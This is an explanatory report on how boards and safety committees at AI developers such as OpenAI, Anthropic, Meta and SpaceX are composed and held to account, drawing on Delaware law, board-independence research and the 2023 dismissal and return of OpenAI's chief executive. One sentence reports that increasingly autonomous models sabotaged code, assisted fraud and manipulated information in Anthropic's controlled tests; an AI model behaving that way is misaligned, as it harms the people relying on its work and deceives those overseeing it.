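# Boards and safety committees at AI developers: who sits on them and who holds them to account

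## Who governs an AI developer, and what are boards and safety committees for?

AI developers are the companies that build and release large AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) and xAI (part of SpaceX since 2026). Each answers to a board of directors, which has final legal authority over the company, appoints the chief executive and can usually dismiss them. Several also have safety committees, which review whether a model is too dangerous to release. Governments have so far left most release decisions to the companies, so whether anyone can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model depends largely on who sits on the boards and committees.

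### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company but don't run it. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies, gives that job to the board. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the directors manage the business themselves or direct the people who do. In practice, they meet several times a year and leave the daily work to management (the chief executive and other officers). The holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. Shareholders who think a chief executive is reckless therefore have to persuade the directors to act or replace them.

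Part of the directors' job is to monitor management, which means finding out what managers are doing, judging it, and stopping or replacing them where necessary. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, explains the two legal duties behind this work. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves, and to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them.

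Courts enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, and a company's charter can free its directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under the "business judgment rule", judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. A board that properly considered a safety team's warning would therefore be hard to sue, whether it released the model anyway or held it back and gave up months of revenue. Since the law allows either choice, a great deal depends on who the directors are.

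### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may look after employees, customers or the public only as far as this also serves the shareholders.

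The difference is clearest when control of a company changes hands. Ordinary directors must then try to get the best available price for shareholders. In July 2026 a Delaware court held for the first time that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. It was running out of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved it, arguing only that they had barely looked for a better offer. The judge dismissed the case because the shareholders had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the company's public purpose or the other people affected.

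Directors of a public benefit corporation have unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can make them do it. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they owe no duty to the people the company's public purpose is meant to serve. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

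A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly ended that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

### Who fills the seats

Directors owe the same duties no matter who appointed them, but they have good reason to listen to the people who can remove them. Ordinarily each share carries one vote, and investors choose the board. Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models alongside their other businesses, work this way.

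Founders who want to raise money without giving up control often keep shares with extra votes, as at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta and controls about 60.6% of its votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). In October 2026 his holding companies approved a change to Meta's charter just by signing a written consent, as Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) records. The change creates nonvoting shares, which Meta can sell to pay for AI data centres without weakening Zuckerberg's control. A committee of independent directors (non-employees with no ties to the company or its managers that would sway their judgment) had proposed terms that would end the extra votes if Zuckerberg died, left or sharply cut his stake. Zuckerberg would not support those terms, but the committee still unanimously recommended the plan.

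Elon Musk has even more control at SpaceX, with 85% of the vote according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. A board can usually dismiss even a controlling founder as chief executive, though the founder can then replace the board. SpaceX, however, told investors that only the holders of its ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chair. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this provision "not common" in an interview with Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, though other governance experts said its full effect would depend on SpaceX's founding documents.

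Stock exchanges also relax their rules for a "controlled company", in which one shareholder or group has most of the votes. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX therefore need not have a majority of independent directors. Meta has the same exemption but has kept an independent majority.

A nonprofit can also control a company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors usually choose their own successors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns about 26% of OpenAI Group but appoints all of its directors (The Conversation, 2026). Microsoft owns slightly more but appoints no directors.

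Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Staff, users or members could also elect directors. The Future of Life Institute compared the legal structures of eight American and Chinese developers and did not describe any directors elected this way.

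Executives hold some board seats. Musk chairs SpaceX's board, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs Anthropic's. Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company.

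### Board committees and management committees

Many developers have a body with "safety" in its name, but its power is hard to judge from the name alone. A board safety committee consists of directors whom the board appoints, and it reports to the board. Delaware law lets such a committee use all but a few of the board's powers, the exceptions including changing the bylaws, so with the right mandate it can order a chief executive to hold back a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require such a delay.

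A management safety committee consists of employees or executives. Management appoints it and receives its reports, and it can stop only what management has agreed to let it stop. If the chief executive disagrees with it, the chief executive normally wins. But its members work with the models every day and understand the test results far better than most directors.

A company may have both advisory and decision-making bodies, or leave unclear which kind it has. The main public evidence is in developers' *safety frameworks*, the policies that set out which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. Only three described oversight of risk by the board or a board committee. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on this point, Anthropic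 scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether they advise or decide. In most of the companies, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to release a model.

These scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, and a board may do more or less than its framework describes. They are also out of date. Anthropic lost marks for having no designated risk committee, but its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing shows that its board has one. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

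### Why the question is sharper for AI

All large companies have to worry about whether directors can control managers. Three features of AI development make the problem worse.

Much of the harm an AI developer could cause would fall on people outside the company. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and any damage beyond the company's worth falls on the victims or the public. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even a board that serves shareholders perfectly could therefore accept more risk than the public would. Outside penalties can move some of the cost back to the company, though sometimes late. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. The Straits Times'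 *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings.

Managers also know far more than directors. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers' reports. This makes sense for part-time overseers, but it leaves them dependent on the people they oversee. At an AI developer, the evidence of danger is often in internal tests that few outsiders could interpret. Managers may have incomplete information too. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in Anthropic's controlled tests.

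Competition between developers also makes it harder for a board to delay a release. Israel told TIME that a developer gains an obvious economic advantage from having the best model on the market early, while every extra week of testing gives its safety researchers more confidence. A delay is sure to hurt the company commercially, but the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. Managers can also argue that stopping would only give the lead to a less careful rival, which is hard for a director to answer because it is sometimes true.

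This pressure acts strongly even on Anthropic, which talks openly about the danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the release of new capabilities, and that same month Anthropic launched a model shortly after OpenAI released one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry did. When the shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise depends on the person who made it unless a board can hold that person to it.

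### What the law leaves to the companies

AI developers largely govern themselves on safety. They have always had to obey general law, and directors may not break the law to make a profit. But until 2026 almost no law specified who must oversee the safety of a developer's models, what those people had to know, or whether they could stop a release. Even a controlled company on an American stock exchange must have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors to oversee its financial reporting, but no exchange required an equivalent for safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but companies still choose who sits on the overseeing body.

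Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in 2024 that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". Anthropic's founders thought the benefit corporation form was too weak by itself. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic responded by creating the trust, but the trust is also a private body, so the same doubts apply to it.

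Whether any of these bodies can check management depends on whether it learns of problems, is willing to act, and can make its decisions last. A committee that sees only what the chief executive sends it will miss whatever the chief executive would rather not discuss. Directors who owe their seats to management, or who hold valuable shares, may understand a danger and still vote for release. Even a board that has the legal power to act may see its decision reversed. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, Altman had the job back, and Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, were leaving the board.

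## What makes a board able to check management?

Economists and legal scholars have studied boards for decades, mostly at large public American companies. They can't watch directors deliberate, so they compare the make-up of boards with things they can measure, such as company profits, chief executives' pay and how often chief executives lose their jobs after a bad year. Most of this work concerns whether directors know enough and are willing to act, and hardly any of it covers what happens to their decisions afterwards.

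### Do independent directors help?

An early study, Weisbach's *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (1988), suggested that outside directors (people who don't work for the company) help a board check management. Chief executives were much more likely to leave after poor results where outsiders held at least 60% of the seats, according to the law professor Frederick Tung in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (2011).

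In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) studied a large sample of big American companies over a long period and found that those with more independent boards performed no better than the others, even though replacing failing managers ought to improve performance. They measured independence as the fraction of independent directors minus the fraction of insiders, so a ten-person board with seven independent directors, two executives and the company's outside lawyer would score 0.5. Unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this improved their performance.

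Board research is hard to interpret. If struggling companies add independent directors, a simple comparison will make those directors look less effective than they are. It could also make them look more effective than they are, because companies that are ready to dismiss a failing chief executive may also tend to appoint many outsiders. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, who surveyed the field, suggested that many of its findings reflect both how companies choose directors and what those directors then do.

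Boards with independent majorities have also overseen disasters. When the energy company Enron collapsed, eleven of its fourteen directors were independent. Tung offers two possible explanations for the weak results, and there is evidence for both. Directors who meet the formal definition may not be independent enough, or independence may help only at companies that outsiders can understand.

### Independent on paper

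American listing rules on director independence focus mostly on financial and family ties between a director and the company or its executives. Friendship, shared clubs and large donations to a director's employer don't automatically disqualify anyone.

A Delaware judge took a broader view in a 2003 case that Tung describes. The software company Oracle had asked a committee of two Stanford professors to decide how to handle a shareholder lawsuit against some of its directors. One of the accused directors was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the committee members. A second was a Stanford graduate who had steered millions in donations to the university. Oracle's chief executive, also accused, had given Stanford millions and was considering giving more. The judge doubted that the committee could be impartial and refused its request to dismiss the suit. Under some definitions,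 including the New York Stock Exchange's, the two professors could still have qualified as independent directors.

Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tested whether much weaker ties matter. According to Tung, they studied America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005 and counted what each formally independent director had in common with the chief executive: university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline and industry. They classed directors with two or more such ties as socially dependent. A formally independent majority made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. Where most directors were both formally and socially independent, chief executives were paid about $3.3 million less, against an average of $12.8 million. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to leave, and their pay dropped less when the share price fell.

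Hwang and Kim found that later profits were lower at companies where social ties between directors and the chief executive had pushed up pay. This is some evidence against the explanation that pay is higher because a complicated company needs a board that works closely with its chief executive. But they didn't control for every other kind of influence inside a board, such as whether the chief executive had been in office before the directors who set the pay.

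Stricter independence rules don't necessarily make a board more independent of management. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the stock exchanges began to require an independent majority on most boards. Some companies complied without replacing anyone because their existing directors counted as independent under the new definition, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017). Wintoki and Xi (2019) report that others replaced insiders with outsiders who had social or similar ties to the executives.

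AI developers draw on a small pool of people, many of whom studied the same subjects and worked at the same few companies. By Hwang and Kim's criteria, a director with technical knowledge of AI would often count as socially dependent on a chief executive from the same field. A developer may have to accept some social dependence to get directors who can understand a safety test.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

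Social ties are hard to measure, but it is easy to look up when a director joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used this date to estimate how far a chief executive had shaped the board. Chief executives usually have some say over new directors. At the very least they approve the list of candidates that the company puts to shareholders, who nearly always elect it. A director who was there first owes the chief executive no such favour, and may have taken part in the hiring. The measure is a simple fraction:

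*Co-option = directors appointed after the current chief executive took office ÷ all directors*

Co-option is the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive, so a board of ten with seven such directors has a co-option of 0.7. A second version weights each director by years served, because influence may grow with time. If three directors on a board of five joined after the chief executive and have served two years each, while the other two have served nine years each, the simple measure is 0.6 but the weighted one is 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25.

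Coles and colleagues applied the measure to companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. Average co-option was 0.47, meaning that 47% of the average board had joined under the sitting chief executive. About 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, but roughly half of those had also joined under the sitting chief executive.

A bad year for the shares made the chief executive's dismissal more likely, but much less so on co-opted boards. When co-option rose by one standard deviation, from 0.47 to about 0.79, the link between poor returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect on the link. The one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was also associated with 7% more pay for the chief executive, or about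 $345,000 a year, and 3% more capital spending. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with tougher monitoring.

Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so the study counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, though some may have been voluntary. The effect also lost statistical significance in one version of the test, which removed the influence of the chief executive's tenure and allowed for several other features of the board. At companies whose shares had only kept pace with the market, early departures were more common where co-option was higher, probably because co-option rises during a chief executive's time in office and departures come at the end of it. The results therefore show only that co-opted boards respond less to bad performance, not that they never part with a chief executive.

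The listing rules of 2002 forced companies without an independent majority to find new independent directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive. The rules were meant to make boards tougher, but they raised co-option at these companies. Coles and colleagues used this forced increase to help separate the effect of co-option from other differences between companies, and most of their results held.

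Co-option, the share of directors appointed after the CEO took office, is less useful for companies run by their founders. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX and Dario Amodei at Anthropic have been in charge for almost all of the time those companies have existed, so co-option is close to 1 at all three, whatever their directors are like. It is more useful to ask who can choose the directors. The founder can at Meta and SpaceX, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of them at Anthropic.

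### What directors can find out

A willing director still needs to know what is going on. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested whether outside directors do better at companies that outsiders find easier to understand. They also used the new American rules, which forced some companies to add independent directors. This avoids much of the problem that companies may change their boards because they are in trouble.

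To estimate how hard a company was to understand, they looked at the financial analysts who forecast its earnings. A company was harder to understand if few analysts followed it, if their forecasts disagreed, or if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. The researchers then compared performance in 2000 with performance in 2005. On average, adding independent directors made no difference, much as Bhagat and Black had found. But the average combined gains at companies that were easy to understand with losses at those that were hard to understand. Tung reports the size of the effect for the easiest and hardest quarter of companies:

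| Effect of a 10% rise in the share of independent directors | Easiest to understand | Hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the replacement cost of assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Even specialists struggle to interpret the evidence about AI, which could make it harder for an AI developer's board to check management. Analysts' forecasts are a crude measure of this difficulty, because directors can ask for internal documents that analysts never see, and managers can make forecasting easier or harder by choosing what to tell analysts. An AI developer with predictable revenue might seem easy to understand by this measure even if nobody outside the company could see its safety problems.

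The study also tested whether expertise explained the results, but directors with financial expertise, academic posts or executive jobs elsewhere made no significant difference to performance. None of these is technical knowledge of the company's products, which a director would need to question a safety team's findings.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

Companies differ in how hard they are to understand, but managers also decide what to tell directors. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2007, built a mathematical model of that decision. The board in the model both advises the chief executive and monitors them. The chief executive wants the advice, hates to lose control, and knows things that the board needs for both jobs. The model runs as follows:

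1. Shareholders elect a board with a degree of independence *I*, between 0 and 1. The more independent the directors are, the less it costs them to confront the chief executive.
2. The company faces a major decision, and the chief executive learns which options are open. Sometimes the board learns this for itself. Otherwise the chief executive decides whether to tell it.
3. Directors who know the options can work out which is best. The board then decides how hard to monitor, which sets its chance of taking control of the decision.
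4. If the board takes control, it chooses. If it doesn't, the chief executive chooses after hearing its advice.

Shareholders lose more the further the choice is from the best one. The chief executive prefers a choice at a distance *g* from the best one, perhaps a bigger or more prestigious project, and also gets a private benefit *b* from staying in control.

A board is more likely to take control if it is informed. Its chance of doing so is *I* × (*s* + *g*²) if it is informed and *I* × *g*² if it is not, where *s* is the uncertainty about the best choice that remains after the chief executive has heard the board's advice. A chief executive who informs the board therefore raises the chance of losing control by *I* × *s*, and this increase is larger for a more independent board.

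In return the chief executive gets better advice, which reduces the uncertainty from 1/12 (its value in the model with no useful advice) to *s*. Comparing the gain with the cost gives a threshold. When control is worth more to the chief executive than *s*, the chief executive tells the board the truth only if

*I* ≤ (1/12 − *s*) ÷ (*s* × (*b* − *s*))

Above that level of independence, the board learns nothing from the chief executive. As an invented example, if *g* = 1/12 and *b* = 4, the model gives *s* = 1/36 and a threshold of about 0.5. When only the chief executive knows the options, a board with independence 0.4 learns them and takes control 1.4% of the time, while a board with independence 0.6 learns nothing and takes control 0.4% of the time. The more independent board intervenes less often, and does so without knowing the options. The percentages are small because of how the model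 is scaled, so only the direction of the difference matters.

Shareholders in the model can elect a friendlier board, one just below the level of independence at which the chief executive would stop sharing information. They can also elect a fully independent board and accept that it will know only what it finds out for itself. This makes sense when the chief executive cares a great deal about control and the board has a reasonable chance of discovering things on its own. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence won't improve oversight unless the board also gets better access to information.

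A company can also divide advising and monitoring between two boards, as Germany's system does. A management board advises the chief executive and a supervisory board monitors. The chief executive can speak freely to the advisers because they can't overrule anyone, and making the supervisors more independent no longer does any harm. But a chief executive who values control will still tell the supervisors nothing. The model also assumes that the advisers keep what they hear to themselves.

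A board safety committee that only monitors is in much the same position as those supervisors. The chief executive gets little useful advice in return for being frank with it, so the committee needs its own access to test results and the staff who produced them. Giving employees seats could also help, since an employee may know about a problem without hearing of it from the chief executive.

Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards, which makes it hard to know how well their model describes real companies. The pattern that Duchin and colleagues found fits the model, but it would also fit if managers were honest and outside directors struggled to understand complicated businesses. Real directors can also demand reports and dismiss a chief executive who withholds them. Adams and Ferreira leave this out of the model because part-time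 directors may not know what to ask for. That is plausible for an AI developer, where a director may not know that a particular test exists.

Companies may also adjust to a stricter board by becoming more open. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay studied companies that the new rules had forced to add independent directors. They found changes in the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew, and to some extent in what managers disclosed, and suggested that companies can adapt their transparency to their boards. Being open with investors isn't the same as being candid with directors, but the result suggests that a stricter board won't always be less informed.

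### A worked example

Suppose that managers are about to release a dangerous model and only the board can stop them. In this invented example, the board has a 60% chance of learning about the problem, a 70% chance of being willing to act if it learns, and a 50% chance that its decision stands if it acts. It would therefore stop 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% of such releases.

Now suppose that shareholders bring in stricter directors, which raises the board's willingness to act to 0.9. The chief executive responds by telling the board less, and the board's chance of learning about a problem falls to 0.3. The board now stops 13.5% of problems (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5). The second and fourth rows below show two changes that would have helped.

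| Board | Learns of the problem | Willing to act | Decision sticks | Problems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Stricter, equally well informed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Stricter, but told less | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Original, with decisions harder to reverse | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 33.6% |

The stricter board does better than the original as long as its chance of learning about a problem stays above roughly 0.47. Whether independence helps therefore depends on how much the chief executive holds back. The friendly-boards model predicts that the chief executive will share less with a stricter board, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much less. The fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is an assumption.

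The calculation also assumes that the chance a decision sticks stays at 0.5 when the directors change, though staff and investors might defer more to a board they regard as independent, or resent it more. The steps may also affect each other, since directors who expect to lose a fight have less reason to start one. The calculation counts only the dangerous models that the board stops. It leaves out safe models that a nervous board delays needlessly, a real drawback that managers will certainly point out.

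### Time and specialist committees

Directors also need time, and many hold seats on several boards or run another company. Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards had lower profits and lower market values relative to their assets, and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance. Boards that were independent but busy were no more likely to do so than boards dominated by insiders.

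The effect of busy directors seems to depend on the kind of company. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan, in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013), found that busy directors added value at newly listed companies, probably because those companies needed experienced advisers with good contacts. The benefit was smallest at the biggest, most established companies, which need monitoring more. Anthropic is both newly listed and very large. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on its board's risk committee, also runs Novartis. His experience of running a heavily regulated company is useful on the committee, but that job also limits the time he can give it.

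Evidence on specialist risk committees comes mainly from banks, which resemble AI developers in that they can look very profitable for years while building up the risk of a rare, enormous loss. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

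Most of that score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, who is a manager, and how senior and well paid that person was relative to other executives. Only part of it depended on whether the board's risk committee met often and had members with relevant experience. The study is therefore better evidence for a powerful risk officer working with an active committee than for a committee alone. Existing caution may also explain both why some banks hired strong risk officers and why they avoided dangerous loans, in which case the officers deserve less credit.

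Reporting lines may matter as well. In a 2012 study of banks in the same crisis, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board lost less than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or another manager. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to results or went with worse ones. An AI developer could likewise have its head of safety report to the board, which would give directors a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

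### Applying this to AI developers

Almost all of these studies measure performance financially, and usually count it as poor when the shares did worse than the market or profits fell. By that measure, a chief executive who released a dangerous but popular model would be a good performer until something went wrong. Evidence that outside directors dismiss failing chief executives therefore shows little about whether they would dismiss a reckless one who was making the company a lot of money. The bank studies are the most relevant because they measured exposure to extreme losses, but those losses fell first on the banks themselves, while an AI developer's mistakes could mainly hurt other people.

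The companies in the samples also differ from some AI developers in who controls the board. In most of them, no single shareholder can replace the board, and the chief executive's influence comes from helping to choose the candidates. A founder with most of the votes doesn't need that influence. The Meta directors who failed to get limits on Zuckerberg's extra votes may have been as independent as any in the S&P 1500, but they were negotiating with the person who could remove them. The studies don't cover developers under a nonprofit or a trust, where the balance of power is different again. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an average across hundreds of ordinary companies is weak evidence about any one of them.

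The arguments about incentives apply to AI developers better than the numbers do. A chief executive can withhold awkward facts from a trust's appointees as easily as from shareholders' representatives, and people tend to be lenient with someone who helped choose them, whatever the company's legal form. These effects could be stronger at AI developers, because directors there depend heavily on managers to explain the technology.

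The research is least helpful on whether a board's decision lasts. Studies of dismissal use yearly records of who was chief executive and count those who left. Such records would probably not show what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive on a Friday and had to accept him back the following week.

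## Why was OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive reversed in 2023?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money, and the charity's board stayed in charge of both. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced it had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The following Tuesday it agreed to take him back.

### The six directors

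The board's members chose their own successors, and investors could not vote them out. Their duty was to the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to earn investors a return.

| Director | Position | Signed the dismissal? | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | Chief executive again; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
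| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | No | President again, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Yes | Left the board, and the company in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre | Yes | Left the board |

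The independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, held no shares in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, who also worked for Elon Musk, left during the year, and nobody replaced them. On a board of six, the three independent directors could at most force a tie, so they needed Sutskever's vote. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, recorded in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit-making, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it became feasible only when the departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

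Only one of the board's six members, Toner, had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. That share, known as co-option, was far below the average that Coles and colleagues found, and their results suggest that such a board would be unusually willing to dismiss its chief executive.

### Five days in November

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Altman testified that he was completely shocked and warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. He remembered calling it "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). The directors replied that it was too late to stop.

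The board's announcement gave one reason, without examples: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports that three colleagues, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, were leaving too.

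Over the weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. Toner disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute.

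OpenAI's executives also told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Few directors of an ordinary company could say that, because they work for its shareholders, but a charity's directors serve its mission, which a dangerous company might in principle harm more by surviving than by closing. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

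On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a second statement, the board said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it again gave no examples. Shear, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, did not know why the board had dismissed Altman. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

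Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 people, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed, saying publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

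Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the firm Thrive Capital were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. No one can tell how many people signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, for the money, or because everyone around them was signing. In the letter, employees mainly criticized the process the board had followed.

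Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that things looked "very bad" for his return and that the directors didn't care if everyone quit. By Tuesday the directors had agreed to terms. Altman testified that he had required the old board to leave and be replaced by one that "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer pressed him about a further condition, that Nadella approve the new directors, according to California Insider. In return, the departing directors demanded an outside investigation.

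Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, and its other members were former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, which was a partial win for the old directors. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

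### What the directors say they didn't know

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release, in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. She said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis, then still on the board, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" at not hearing about the release beforehand.

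In a 2024 podcast, Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases "outright lying to the board". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* goes through her five examples. Besides the release of ChatGPT, they include Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner said he hadn't disclosed this to the board, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. This last claim matters most for oversight, because directors need to know how a company checks its models to judge whether the checks work.

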